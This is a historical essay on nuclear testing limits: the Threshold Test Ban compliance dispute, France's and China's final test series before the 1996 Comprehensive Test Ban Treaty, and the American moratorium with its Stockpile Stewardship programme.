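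Designers could not predict yields perfectly. If they aimed for exactly 150 kilotons and were equally likely to miss high or low, about half of their tests would be illegal. The two governments therefore had an oral understanding about slight, unintentional breaches, but it left unclear how close to the limit a country could aim. Scowcroft, Kissinger's successor as national security adviser, reviewed the understanding in 1976. Iklé (1976), the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned him that the American position was uncertain and supported work on tighter criteria.

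### The quarrel over compliance

Between 1976 and early 1985 the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large, and the Soviet Union sent eight in return. Timerbaev, who kept a list, says that both sides made these inquiries quietly and that differences in geology explained many of the cases.

American critics of the treaty thought the Soviet Union was cheating. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited Soviet tests that American analysts had estimated at well above 150 kilotons, even at the middle of their range. It complained that the US government had then halved its estimates, and that the Soviet Union nearly doubled its yields within a year. On this view, officials had changed the measurement to avoid admitting a violation.

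However, there was a good scientific reason to lower the estimates. The rock in Kazakhstan was harder than in Nevada, so a formula fitted to Nevada tests would overestimate Soviet yields. Estimates in modern databases may also need correcting, as Johnston warns that seismic yields for the Kazakhstan site from 1964 to 1976 may be 30 per cent too high. At Novaya Zemlya, no test after the limit had a magnitude above 6.00, whereas at least 11 of the 20 earlier tests did. This is consistent with broad compliance, but it cannot rule out small breaches, especially in Kazakhstan.

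As a partial remedy, the treaty's protocol required the two governments to exchange maps and geological data for their test sites, along with the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area. These calibration tests had to be as close to 150 kilotons as possible, and no smaller than 15. Each side could then compare a known yield with the signal it had recorded. But the governments were slow to use this remedy, because the exchange was due only when both countries ratified the treaty, and the dispute over measurement became a reason for the United States not to ratify.

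Other obstacles had delayed ratification before that. Kissinger had told Gromyko that the United States would not ratify until the two countries agreed on peaceful nuclear explosions, and they did not sign a treaty on those until 28 May 1976, two months after the weapons limit began. The new treaty set the same 150-kiloton limit on each explosion and allowed observers at the largest group explosions. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger blamed indifference in the United States, where he said most liberals wanted a complete ban and conservatives saw no reason to rescue a treaty liberals had abandoned. By March 1977, even the Joint Chiefs wanted both treaties ratified as soon as possible, according to papers released by the Defense Department.

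### The 1990 protocols

In the 1980s President Reagan continued to observe the limit but wanted better verification before ratification. In a directive held by the Reagan Library, he added that the United States might need high-yield tests again in the long term. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly measured explosions at each other's test sites. According to Timerbaev, who cites a Russian weapons scientist, the one in Nevada yielded 180 kilotons, although the agreed maximum was 150.

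New protocols, signed on 1 June 1990, let inspectors measure large tests at the test site. Their main tool was the hydrodynamic method, which uses instruments near the device to record how fast the shock wave travels through the rock. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so inspectors can calculate the yield without relying on distant seismic readings. They can also use the result to calibrate seismic readings from later tests.

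Inspectors gained access to test sites during preparations, received rock samples and could examine how crews had placed the container holding the device. Both countries also exchanged information about their testing programmes. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 14 years after the two governments began observing its limit.

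## France's last tests, 1995–96

France never joined the treaties of 1963 and 1974, although it had tested only underground since 1975. It suspended its tests in April 1992, resumed them in September 1995 and ended them permanently in January 1996, after six more. President Jacques Chirac, who resumed the tests, said openly that France was testing because a ban was coming and that it would sign the ban afterwards. The series was still smaller than a normal year of French testing. Under Chirac's predecessor, François Mitterrand, France had tested 88 times in less than 11 years, or about eight times a year.

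### The suspension of 1992

On 8 April 1992 the prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told the National Assembly that Mitterrand was suspending that year's tests in the Pacific. The same day, Mitterrand wrote to President George Bush that he might reverse the decision if other countries did not do the same. The letter appears in *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an exhibition by CEA/DAM, the weapons division of the French Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt the previous October, and the United States followed later in 1992. Britain had to stop too, because it used the American test site.

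The French weapons designers objected to the halt in testing. Politicians imposed it without real consultation, according to an official history of the weapons division (CEA/DAM, 2025). The division's director, Roger Baléras, wanted more full-scale tests before his staff relied entirely on simulation. He wanted to prove designs that would tolerate small manufacturing differences, and to run physics experiments with many instruments. The division had also studied the trouble the United States had resuming tests and approving new warheads after the 1958–61 moratorium.

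The designers had expected limits on testing, but not so soon. In 1989 they began to consider how laboratory experiments could replace nuclear tests. In 1991 they started a programme called PALEN, whose name is a French abbreviation of "preparation for the limitation of nuclear tests". They had planned to carry out some of the experiments it needed in 1992, but the suspension prevented this.

By July 1993 Mitterrand was sharing power with a conservative government, and he appointed a commission under Admiral Jacques Lanxade, the chief of the defence staff, to study whether France needed to resume testing. The commission concluded that it did, but Mitterrand did not act on its advice before he left office in May 1995.

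Negotiations on the CTBT opened in Geneva in January 1994. Arnett, in a review of that year's talks, writes that the approaching presidential election kept the French delegation from moving on some key issues. In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, set the end of 1996 as the target for completing the ban. Any French president who wanted to test and still sign on time therefore had to test soon.

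### Chirac's announcement

Chirac had opposed the suspension since 1992, and during his election campaign said he would consider lifting it after consulting experts. In early June 1995, a panel of military experts advised him to resume testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the panel thought scientists still lacked the information to rely on simulation and that laboratory substitutes had to be ready by 2002.

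On 13 June, about four weeks after taking office, Chirac announced eight tests between September and the following May. He said France would then sign the treaty in the autumn of 1996 without reservations. He presented the tests as a condition for signing, because France first had to make sure its weapons were safe and reliable and that it could switch to simulation.

A committee of the French Sénat defended this reasoning in a report that autumn. It called the chosen dates the last possible window for a test series, since the tests had to finish before the negotiations did. It also argued that France was only completing a series that Mitterrand had interrupted. That description fits some of the experiments, which designers had planned for 1992, but because of the coming ban, France had to carry them out in 1995 and 1996 or give them up.

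At the May conference, France and the other nuclear powers had promised to test as little as possible until the treaty was ready, though they had refused to commit to a continued halt. The senators thought a short final series was consistent with that promise, and said it would include at most eight tests and probably fewer.

The first test took place exactly 12 weeks after the announcement, much faster than the American return to the Pacific in 1962. France still had its test centre in Polynesia, and its designers had had three years to prepare for a decision they wanted.

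### The six tests

France tested at two atolls, Moruroa and Fangataufa. The yields it announced were mostly upper limits.

| Date | Atoll | Announced yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1995 | Moruroa | under 20 |
| 1 October 1995 | Fangataufa | under 110 |
| 27 October 1995 | Moruroa | under 60 |
| 21 November 1995 | Moruroa | under 40 |
| 27 December 1995 | Moruroa | under 30 |
| 27 January 1996 | Fangataufa | about 120 |

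Even at those upper limits, the six tests together would have released about 380 kilotons, roughly 1 per cent of the energy of Hardtack I. According to CEA/DAM, five of them supported the move to simulation and one was to approve a new warhead, the TN 75. In a statement on the first test, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001), the Defence Ministry also gave the test's purpose as developing simulation.

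The TN 75 warhead was for the M45 missile, which France's new class of missile submarines would carry. Designers had been working on it since 1985, aiming to make it hard to detect by radar and resistant to missile defences. France suspended testing in 1992, before they could hold the warhead's final test. Without that test, France would have had to put a highly refined but not fully proven weapon on its submarines, or keep using older warheads. The TN 75 entered service in 1997 on the first of the new submarines.

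Some of the other tests were meant to prove "robust" designs that could later replace ageing warheads. Others were physics experiments that varied features of a device and measured how the explosion changed. The government said it was not developing new types of weapon or more powerful ones. The robust designs did sacrifice some performance for reliability, whereas many of the last American tests of 1958 had aimed to make warheads smaller and lighter.

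### How tests calibrate a simulation

A weapons simulation is a set of computer programs that calculate each stage of an explosion. They predict how the high explosive compresses the nuclear material, how the chain reaction grows and how it sets off fusion. The equations depend on how materials behave at temperatures and pressures that are very hard to produce in a laboratory, so the first predictions may be wrong.

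Designers therefore calibrate the programs against real explosions. They calculate what a device should do, explode it, and compare the instrument readings with the calculation. They then correct the program and repeat with a different device. After many rounds, the program should also predict explosions that nobody has carried out.

Laboratory experiments can check parts of the calculation. France planned an X-ray machine, AIRIX, to photograph metal as high explosive crushed it, without any nuclear yield. It also planned a giant laser, the Laser Mégajoule, to heat a target about a millimetre wide to conditions similar to those in a hydrogen bomb. The senators' report put the laser's energy at less than a hundred-millionth of such a bomb's. Neither machine could check the whole sequence at once, as a nuclear test could.

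Robust designs reduce the accuracy that the programs need. Energethique, a publication by veterans of the French Atomic Energy Commission, explains that such a design operates far from the point where the weapon would fail. As an invented example, suppose a program can predict the energy of a hydrogen bomb's primary, or fission trigger, to within 10 per cent. That is accurate enough to show that the weapon will work if it can tolerate a primary 30 per cent too weak, but not if it fails whenever the primary is 5 per cent too weak.

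This is why Chirac could plausibly describe a short series as necessary for France to join a ban. France could keep simulating without further tests, provided it had collected enough measurements before testing stopped for good. But the method does not determine how many tests are enough. Another measurement would nearly always improve the programs a little, so designers facing a permanent ban could have justified eight tests or 18 in much the same way.

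### Whether France needed them

When the series ended, the defence minister, Charles Millon, said that all six tests had been "particularly successful scientifically" and that laboratory simulations could begin within months. He had political reasons to say so, but later events partly support him. France approved a new air-launched warhead, the TNA, in 2009 and a new submarine warhead, the TNO, in 2015, without testing either. According to CEA/DAM's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), renewing both types of warhead proved that the move to simulation had succeeded.

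The robust designs and the test data probably mattered more than the planners expected, because the Laser Mégajoule was late. In 1995 the senators expected it to start working in stages from 2003, but construction only began that year. The laser opened in 2014, five years after France approved the TNA. A prototype provided some data from 2002, but the designers had to approve their first untested warhead without the main machine for studying fusion.

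None of this proves that six tests were necessary, let alone eight. France had already carried out 204, and people outside the weapons division cannot check how much the last tests improved its simulations. The division is also judging its own work. Measuring what France gained would require comparing its simulations with those it could have developed from the older measurements alone, and no such comparison is public.

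Britain and the United States were already converting to simulation using old test data. Wilkie (1995), in *Paris strives to stay in race*, blamed the French position on a failure to realise in time that a ban was possible. PALEN's start in 1991 suggests that this is too harsh on the designers, though they had not finished their experiments when the suspension came. The senators replied to such comparisons that the United States had learned from more than 1,000 tests and had a much larger and more varied arsenal. They also doubted that France could borrow American methods, because the two countries' weapons used different technologies and France wanted to keep its deterrent independent.

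Suzanna van Moyland of VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify arms control agreements, told Wilkie that the official explanation was unconvincing because eight tests were so many and so expensive. She suspected that the military would also test two new warheads, one for submarines and one for an air-launched missile. She was right about the submarine warhead, although the government did not hide that test. The evidence on the air-launched warhead, the TNA, is mixed. France used simulation to approve it in 2009, but the country's strategy for renewing warheads relied on the robust designs tested in 1995–96. The series was therefore useful for future warheads as well as for maintaining existing ones, even if none of the tests involved a finished TNA.

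Wilkie also suggested that weapons laboratories were defending themselves. Without new weapons to design, their best staff might leave, and the laboratories would lose the skills to make even existing ones. The technical arguments could still be right, but the experts who told Chirac that testing was necessary included people whose institutions depended on it. Chirac said the civilian and military experts were unanimous, which would be less surprising if most of them came from the same institutions.

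### Protests and the cut from eight to six

Greenpeace had sent a protest ship, the *Rainbow Warrior II*, from Auckland towards the test site a few hours before Chirac's announcement. Ten years earlier, French agents had sunk its predecessor in Auckland's harbour, killing a crew member. Australia, New Zealand and Japan protested strongly, and campaigners called for boycotts of French goods. In France, polls showed a large majority opposed the tests. French officials complained that China, which was also testing, attracted far less criticism.

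The most violent reaction was in French Polynesia, where rioters burned and looted parts of Papeete, the capital, after the first test. Robie writes in *French nuclear swansong* that the riots destroyed the heart of the city. Many islanders had long objected to the tests, which France had moved there from the Algerian desert in the 1960s.

Critics also feared radioactive pollution. France exploded the devices 600 to 1,200 metres down in volcanic rock, and its government said the radioactive material stayed near each explosion. Some scientists believed the tests had fractured the coral reef at Moruroa more badly than France admitted, and outside experts had limited access. After an international study, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1998 that the remaining radioactivity would have no detectable effect on health and that the atolls needed no clean-up.

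The boycotts did little economic damage. France exported about $17 billion of goods a year to the Asia-Pacific region, but The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* found almost no cost beyond lower sales of prestigious wines in Japan and northern Europe. France remained the world's most popular tourist destination in 1995.

The diplomatic damage was greater. Ten of the European Union's 15 members voted at the United Nations for a halt to testing. The French prime minister, Alain Juppé, had hoped to interest European partners in a shared policy of nuclear deterrence, but few responded. Dominique Moïsi, of the French Institute for International Relations, said that the tests had reinforced France's image as arrogant and selfish and had isolated the country at an important moment for European integration. He and other analysts thought that the political cost had almost certainly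 exceeded the military benefit, though Moïsi admitted that a civilian could not judge the military benefit.

Chirac announced the end of testing on 29 January 1996, two days after the sixth explosion and four months ahead of his deadline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban*, he said that six successful tests were enough and that he was "not insensitive to public opinion". EBSCO's *France Resumes Nuclear Testing* goes further, saying that criticism, protests and boycotts forced him to shorten the series. Robie gives a similar explanation.

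Pressure probably contributed, but France had prepared for a shorter series early on. In late July 1995, before the first explosion and the riots, the press was already reporting a French offer to hold fewer tests. If the eight planned tests included spares in case some failed, as Hardtack I had, a run of successes would have made the last two less valuable. The political damage from testing was also growing, and Chirac was due to visit the United States two days after his announcement. Stopping at six would have been much harder for him if the tests had gone badly.

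### The ban on all yields

France had originally wanted the treaty to allow small nuclear explosions, though sources disagree about how small. ADST (2016), an American collection of diplomats' recollections, says that France and Russia wanted to allow explosions of 10 to 200 tons. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, puts the French figure at 200 to 300 tons. Either range would have covered some of the warhead safety tests that the United States held in 1958. In April 1995 France and Britain gave up their demand for an explicit exception for safety tests, but the question of a permitted yield remained open.

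On 10 August 1995 the French ambassador, Gérard Errera, told the Geneva conference that France would accept a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Australia, which was leading the opposition to the French tests, had proposed this wording. Its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, called a ban on all yields a major step forward, according to The Moscow Times' *France Says Nuclear Tests Will Be Last*. Greenpeace still worried that France could use a clause allowing countries to leave the treaty.

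Other governments did not at first understand that France was also giving up hydronuclear experiments, tests with almost no yield that Los Alamos had invented during the 1958–61 moratorium. President Clinton clarified the American position the next day by committing the United States to a "true zero yield ban". The Pentagon had been pressing him to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tons, and the French announcement weakened its case.

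France accepted a ban on even small explosions 26 days before the first of its last tests, so the results of those tests cannot have persuaded it, though the decision to hold them may have. The senators noted that small explosions could have served as a partial check on the safety of weapons. Without them, France would depend on simulation and on data from the final series. A government that had just promised its designers eight full-scale tests could more easily refuse them small ones afterwards. During the suspension, when the designers had no tests in prospect, French diplomats had tried to keep the right to small explosions.

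The evidence for the effect of the protests is more direct. The Acronym Institute describes France as "forced on the defensive" when it gave up a permitted yield. The senators agreed that the debate over the tests had helped bring about the change in the negotiations, and expected the concession to soften foreign criticism. On this account, the tests contributed to the complete ban mainly by making so many people angry. The two explanations are compatible, since Chirac needed a concession to offer his critics and the final series made that concession easier for his weapons designers to accept.

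The French government has since described its role more favourably. In June 1996 Chirac said he believed France had been the first to propose a ban on all yields. The CEA/DAM exhibition credits France with intense diplomacy for such a ban but omits that France had earlier wanted exceptions. France was the first nuclear power to give up its demand for a permitted yield, but Australia and most non-nuclear countries had already wanted a complete ban.

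The negotiations survived the tests, which some opponents had feared would derail them. By the end of 1995, the Acronym Institute reported, the tests had revived public demand for a complete ban, and the United States, Britain, Russia and France had all come to support one. France signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it in April 1998. It finished dismantling its Pacific test centre that August, so a future French government would have to build a new site before it could resume testing.

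## China's last tests, 1992–96

The other four declared nuclear powers had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, though France later resumed. China tested nine times between May 1992 and July 1996, about twice a year, and stopped eight weeks before the CTBT opened for signature. In October 1993 its government promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996", so its weapons designers had almost three years' notice. They seem to have completed a planned programme in that time without a rush at the end.

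### Nine tests in five years

All nine explosions took place underground at Lop Nor, a desert site in the western region of Xinjiang. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia, 1997), a study for the US Congress, lists yields that the CIA compiled, mainly from press reports. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) draws on what Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos intelligence officer who toured their laboratories and test site in 1990 and stayed in touch with them.

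| Date | CIA estimate (kilotons) | Reed's figure (kilotons) | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 1992 | 700–1,800 | 420 | Shaft |
| 25 September 1992 | 15 | 10 | Tunnel |
| 5 October 1993 | 20–40 | 40–50 | Shaft |
| 10 June 1994 | 10–40 | 50 | Shaft |
| 7 October 1994 | 40–150 | 90 | Shaft |
| 15 May 1995 | 40–150 | 140 | Shaft |
| 17 August 1995 | 20–80 | 90 | Shaft |
| 8 June 1996 | 20–80 | 5 and 90 | Shafts |
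| 29 July 1996 | 1–5 | 10 | Tunnel |

The first test was well above the superpowers' 150-kiloton limit. Reed says China fired two devices at once on 8 June 1996, far enough apart not to disturb each other, so he counts 46 Chinese tests in all. The CIA counts 45.

China held nine tests in the five years from 1992 to 1996, about twice the rate of 1981–91, when it held nine in 11 years. Medalia notes that the pace picked up just as a comprehensive ban began to look plausible. But the new rate of 1.8 tests a year was only slightly higher than the 1.6 China averaged in 1964–80, and it did not increase as the deadline approached. In November 1995, *China's Nuclear Ambition Grows*, published by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, reported that US analysts expected another test that year and perhaps two or three in 1996. China held no more in 1995 and two in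 1996.

Some evidence suggests that China had planned the busier programme before a ban was in prospect. When Stillman visited Lop Nor in autumn 1990, a year before the Soviet Union suspended its tests, crews were already drilling shafts for nuclear devices. Reed also describes designers in Beijing travelling 1,300 kilometres to use a supercomputer for work on advanced weapons they planned to test in 1992.

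Slow drilling would have made a late rush difficult. The crews Stillman saw were cutting through granite at two metres a day. The Chinese rule for containing an explosion was to bury the device at a depth, in metres, of 120 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons. A 90-kiloton test therefore needed a shaft about 540 metres deep, which would have taken one rig nine months. American crews typically took six to eight weeks per shaft. Chinese drilling may have become faster after 1990, but extra tests would still have required more rigs or an early start.

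### What the tests were for

Most Western analysts believe China was developing smaller and lighter warheads. Its early long-range missiles were large and used liquid fuel, and they were exposed to attack while crews raised and fueled them for launch. China was developing solid-fuel replacements that it could move by road or carry on submarines. These needed warheads with a higher yield for their weight. On the American Trident II submarine missile, for example, every kilogram removed from the payload adds about two nautical miles of range. Smaller warheads would also let China put several on one missile.

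Medalia infers this purpose partly from the yields. Among China's tests below about 100 kilotons, most from 1972 to 1992 yielded 10 kilotons or less, but most from 1993 to 1996 yielded well over 20. The earlier tests could have been of primaries, while the later yields would suit complete warheads for the new missiles. He also notes that seven of the nine Chinese tests were in shafts. After 1963 the United States preferred shafts for developing weapons and used tunnels almost entirely for studying the effects of explosions on equipment.

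This evidence is indirect. Chinese engineers may not have used shafts and tunnels as Americans did, and some of the CIA's yield estimates cover very wide ranges. Medalia himself writes that physical data do not reveal the purpose of the smallest tests.

Reed's Chinese contacts gave a different explanation. Several told him or Stillman that China had finished developing its stockpile with its 25 September 1992 test, and that the later tests concerned engineering, safety and reliability. The October 1993 test was China's first to use insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. During Stillman's 1990 visit, his hosts had admitted that an accidental detonation of a Chinese weapon could produce some nuclear yield. American designers had worked on the same problem in 1958.

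The scientists had an obvious reason to describe their tests as safety measures, but they also made the unflattering admission that the existing weapons were unsafe, which makes the safety motive more credible.

The two explanations may describe the same tests. A safety experiment in the American sense should produce almost no yield, so a "safety and reliability" test of 90 or 140 kilotons must have checked that a weapon still worked at high yield. Insensitive explosive is also less energetic, so designers who adopt it usually have to rework the primary. Reed links the 1993 test to the September 1992 test, the first with a more sophisticated primary. China could have been testing a safer version of a new, light warhead. It is fairly certain that most of the later tests were of substantial weapons rather than small laboratory devices, but much less certain which missile each weapon was for.

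Claims about particular warheads are weaker still. The Wisconsin Project says the large test of May 1992 was reportedly of a warhead for one of two new intercontinental missiles, but Reed connects it to a design that China had tested in the atmosphere in 1980. The Wisconsin Project also says American analysts believe that in the mid-1990s China tested a warhead resembling the American W-88, but it doesn't identify the test or explain the analysts' reasons. A US House committee had accused China of stealing information about the W-88's design.

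### The promise of October 1993

Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998), a report for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), describes China's part in the talks. CISAC's summary of the report starts its account with a statement of 5 October 1993, in which China promised to take an active part and to help conclude the treaty by 1996. According to the summary, "China kept its promise".

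China also tested on 5 October. VERTIC, the London verification group, used public satellite images and seismic data to work out the likely time and place, and published them within hours. In *Unfinished Business* (2009), Johnson writes that Chinese officials first tried to pass the explosion off as an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. Johnson, a former Greenpeace campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, believes the embarrassment led China to make the promise. But the statement is dated the same day as the test, so officials may have prepared it in advance to soften the reaction.

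Once the talks began in January 1994, Chinese negotiators often complained of being rushed. Johnson writes that they kept repeating the 1996 date to make clear that they meant no earlier than 1996. In the summer of 1994 the chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, wanted to present a complete draft so that the treaty could be ready by April 1995. France and Britain objected strongly, China objected more quietly, and he gave up. If he had succeeded, and China had stopped testing when it signed, it would have lost the last four of its nine tests.

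The Chinese military would postpone a test for diplomatic reasons but not cancel it. It had planned one for early May 1995, during the conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Johnson reports that diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for persuading China to wait. The conference extended the treaty on 11 May, and China carried out the test four days later, even though the nuclear powers had promised at the conference to test as little as possible.

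### The claim to peaceful explosions

China wanted the treaty to ban every weapons test that released any nuclear energy. According to the Acronym Institute, it rejected the early American definition of zero yield, which would have allowed yields equal to about four pounds of explosive. But China also wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador in Geneva, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a potentially useful technology forever.

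Almost every other delegation disagreed, because a device for moving rock is essentially a bomb, and the country that exploded it could learn something of military value. China proposed limiting the right to conduct peaceful explosions to the recognised nuclear powers and letting international monitors watch the whole process. India, which called its own 1974 explosion peaceful, then asked for the same right, while Pakistan, normally close to China, opposed any exception.

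In February 1996 Iran suggested allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved it. Several governments liked the idea because they doubted that anyone would ever win such a vote. Campaigners persuaded them that the provision would still give weapons laboratories an excuse to design devices for future requests.

On 6 June 1996 Sha said China could accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canadian and Chinese diplomats then worked out the wording that ended the dispute. The treaty bans these explosions, but a member can ask a review conference to consider permitting them. That conference would have to agree unanimously, and so would a second conference called to amend the treaty. China could therefore say the question remained open, although any single member could block a change.

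### Inspections and entry into force

According to CISAC, China held firmly to two other positions late in the talks. One concerned on-site inspections, in which foreign experts would visit the place of a suspected test. Chinese officials feared that Western governments would abuse these visits to gather intelligence. China also opposed letting governments use information from their own spy satellites and other national systems as evidence for an inspection, although it wanted the treaty's international monitoring system to include satellites. This was reasonable for a country that expected other governments to have better intelligence than its own.

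China also insisted that the treaty should not take effect until every country able to test had joined, meaning the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. This would prevent its rivals from testing while China was bound by the treaty, but it also let any one of those countries block it. Until June 1996, China said it would keep testing as long as the treaty was not in force. Together, the two positions could have left it free to test for many years.

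### The announced last test

On 8 June 1996, two days after Sha's concession, China tested again. Within hours it announced that it would hold one more test before September, "to ensure the safety of its nuclear weapons", and then stop. Poole (1996), in *China to end nuclear tests*, reported that the halt would now begin when the treaty was signed instead of when it took effect. The change mattered because the treaty has still not entered into force.

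China held its final test on the morning of 29 July and declared its moratorium the same day, just before the talks resumed in Geneva. Johnson said Chinese leaders had realised that testing would be very difficult once the treaty was agreed (Poole 1996, *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*). VERTIC's Suzanna van Moyland thought the test also gave China leverage in the final negotiations.

Estimates of its yield differ because seismologists recorded different magnitudes. Sublette, of the Nuclear Weapon Archive, reports an Australian measurement of 4.3 and an estimate of 1 to 5 kilotons. IRIS, an American seismology consortium, measured 5.2 and estimated about 10 kilotons, using the formula *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.3 would give only about 0.6 kilotons by this formula, so the Australians must have used a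 different formula or magnitude scale. Reed's figure of 10 kilotons supports the higher estimate.

The test's purpose is equally uncertain. Poole suggested that China might have been calibrating instruments for later computer simulations or testing one component, such as a trigger. Reed lists it as a possible final safety test of insensitive high explosive.

### Whether China slowed the talks

Johnson believes that the French and Chinese militaries pressed their diplomats to make September 1996 the earliest possible date for a treaty. China's resistance to the 1994 draft supports this view, as does its willingness to accept criticism for each new test. China also gave up its claim to a right to peaceful nuclear explosions only when it had two tests left, the first of them imminent. Many negotiators had long suspected that the claim was a bargaining chip.

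But the negotiating schedule could also explain the date of that concession. The chairman had presented a draft treaty at the end of May, and negotiators were working towards a deadline of 28 June, so every government had to decide which demands to drop. The US Congress had already set 30 September 1996 as its target for the treaty. China was not the main cause of delay either. France had opposed the 1994 draft more strongly than China had, and Russia did not formally accept a ban on all yields until May 1996.

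The dispute over inspections is the best evidence that China also cared about the terms. China was still objecting to the inspection rules after its last test, when delay could no longer give it time for another. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, another paper from the Stanford centre, argues that a ban would restrict China's nuclear programme more than those of the other powers, which were more mature and better prepared to stop testing. China therefore had reason to worry about loopholes that only more advanced laboratories could use.

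China most likely resisted a treaty in 1995 because it wanted time to finish its tests, but there is little sign that it tried to delay the treaty beyond 1996. Its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions may have been both sincere and a way to gain time, while its objections to inspections were probably sincere.

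## How other states met the 1996 ban, and whether it has held

The United States, Russia and Britain knew as early as France and China that a comprehensive ban was likely in 1996, but none of them tested after 1992. The United States is the clearest exception to the idea that deadlines cause surges, because a law allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996 and the government conducted none. India, which had exploded one device in 1974, prepared to test in 1995, called it off, and tested in May 1998. Pakistan tested later the same month.

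### The 15 unused American tests

The last American test, Divider, took place in Nevada on 23 September 1992. On 2 October President George Bush signed a spending law that restricted further tests. He called the restrictions highly objectionable, but the law also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state.

The law stopped American testing until 1 July 1993. After that it allowed up to five tests a year and 15 in all, mostly to check warheads fitted with modern safety features. One test a year could check reliability, and Britain could carry out one a year in Nevada, but both counted toward these limits. After 30 September 1996 the United States could not test unless another country did.

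Even if the government had used the whole allowance, testing would not have surged. The United States held 21 tests in 1990–92, or seven a year, not counting joint tests with Britain. Fifteen tests between July 1993 and September 1996 would have averaged between four and five a year. Congress had given the weapons laboratories four years' notice but had also limited how many tests they could hold in that time.

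The Joint Chiefs and the laboratories wanted to use at least part of the allowance. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department ran the laboratories, opposed further tests. On 3 July 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would not test before the end of September 1994 as long as no other country did. He said American weapons were safe and reliable. He accepted that more tests could bring some improvements, but thought they would lead other countries to resume testing and would weaken American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

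The laboratories also had less to test than in 1958, when they were trying to finish several new warheads before the deadline. With the Cold War over, Bush had cancelled new nuclear missiles and ended production of the newest submarine warhead, the W88. No nearly finished weapon still needed a final test, as the W47 and France's TN 75 had.

The main remaining argument for testing was safety. In 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell warned Congress that the W88 warhead used ordinary high explosive and sat close to the missile's rocket fuel, so an accident could scatter plutonium. A safer replacement would have needed tests, but the Navy did not think the extra safety justified the cost of redesigning the warhead and perhaps the missile. Without a redesign, there was little to check in the permitted safety tests.

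When testing stopped, crews in Nevada were preparing three tests, Icecap, Gabbs and Greenwater. They had already put up a tall instrument tower over the shaft for Icecap, which was due in spring 1993, and they left it standing. The laboratories could therefore have tested soon after July 1993 if Clinton had agreed.

China broke Clinton's condition by testing on 5 October 1993, three months after he set it. He told the Energy Department to prepare for a possible return to testing but extended the halt anyway, first to September 1995 and later until a treaty took effect. He valued the negotiations more than the right to respond, as Eisenhower had in November 1958 when he kept to the American halt after two late Soviet tests.

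### Stockpile Stewardship

Stockpile Stewardship is the American programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without exploding them. Congress ordered it in a defence law of November 1993, four months after Clinton's decision, so it began as a result of the halt and only later became an argument for making the halt permanent. It cost about $4.5 billion a year at first.

The work begins with taking warheads apart each year to look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of ageing. Scientists then use computer models, checked against records of past explosions, to estimate how much each defect matters. They also carry out subcritical experiments, in which high explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The first took place in Nevada in July 1997. Like the French programme, the American one also relies on an X-ray machine, at Los Alamos, and a giant laser, the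 National Ignition Facility at Livermore.

Like France, the United States had not finished these machines when it signed the treaty. The Livermore laser was built between 1997 and 2009, and it took until December 2022 to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the beams delivered. But American scientists had data from far more past tests than the French did, and they expected to keep using warheads that had already passed testing. Simulating a proven warhead is less demanding than simulating a new design, because the main task is to judge whether small changes from aging matter.

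In the summer of 1995 the US government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence, whether the country needed to keep testing. Drell led the study group, which included veteran weapons designers from Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it meant to keep. The designs already had some performance margin, and there were simple ways to increase it.

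One of these concerned boosting, which uses a little hydrogen gas to strengthen the explosion of a bomb's primary. Part of the gas is tritium, half of which decays in about 12 years. Crews could widen the margin by replacing the tritium more often or supplying more of it, which would make up for some uncertainty about ageing without a nuclear test.

JASON also considered the small tests, of up to 500 tons, that the Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow. It found that such tests could show the beginning of boosting, but that the laboratories would have to repeat them for many years to give lasting confidence in the stockpile. Allowing this would turn a complete ban into another treaty with a yield limit. The finding also weakened the case for a short final series of tests before a ban, since that would not have provided a continuing check.

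The summary appeared in early August 1995, about a week before Clinton committed to a ban on tests of any yield. His policy included safeguards for the laboratories, among them money for Stockpile Stewardship and a promise to consider leaving the treaty if experts could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. Critics saw the programme as a payment to the laboratories for accepting the ban, and they may be partly right. It helps to explain why the laboratories did not get the unused tests back in 1994 or 1995, but not why Clinton gave them up, because he did so before the programme existed.

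### Russia without money or its main test site

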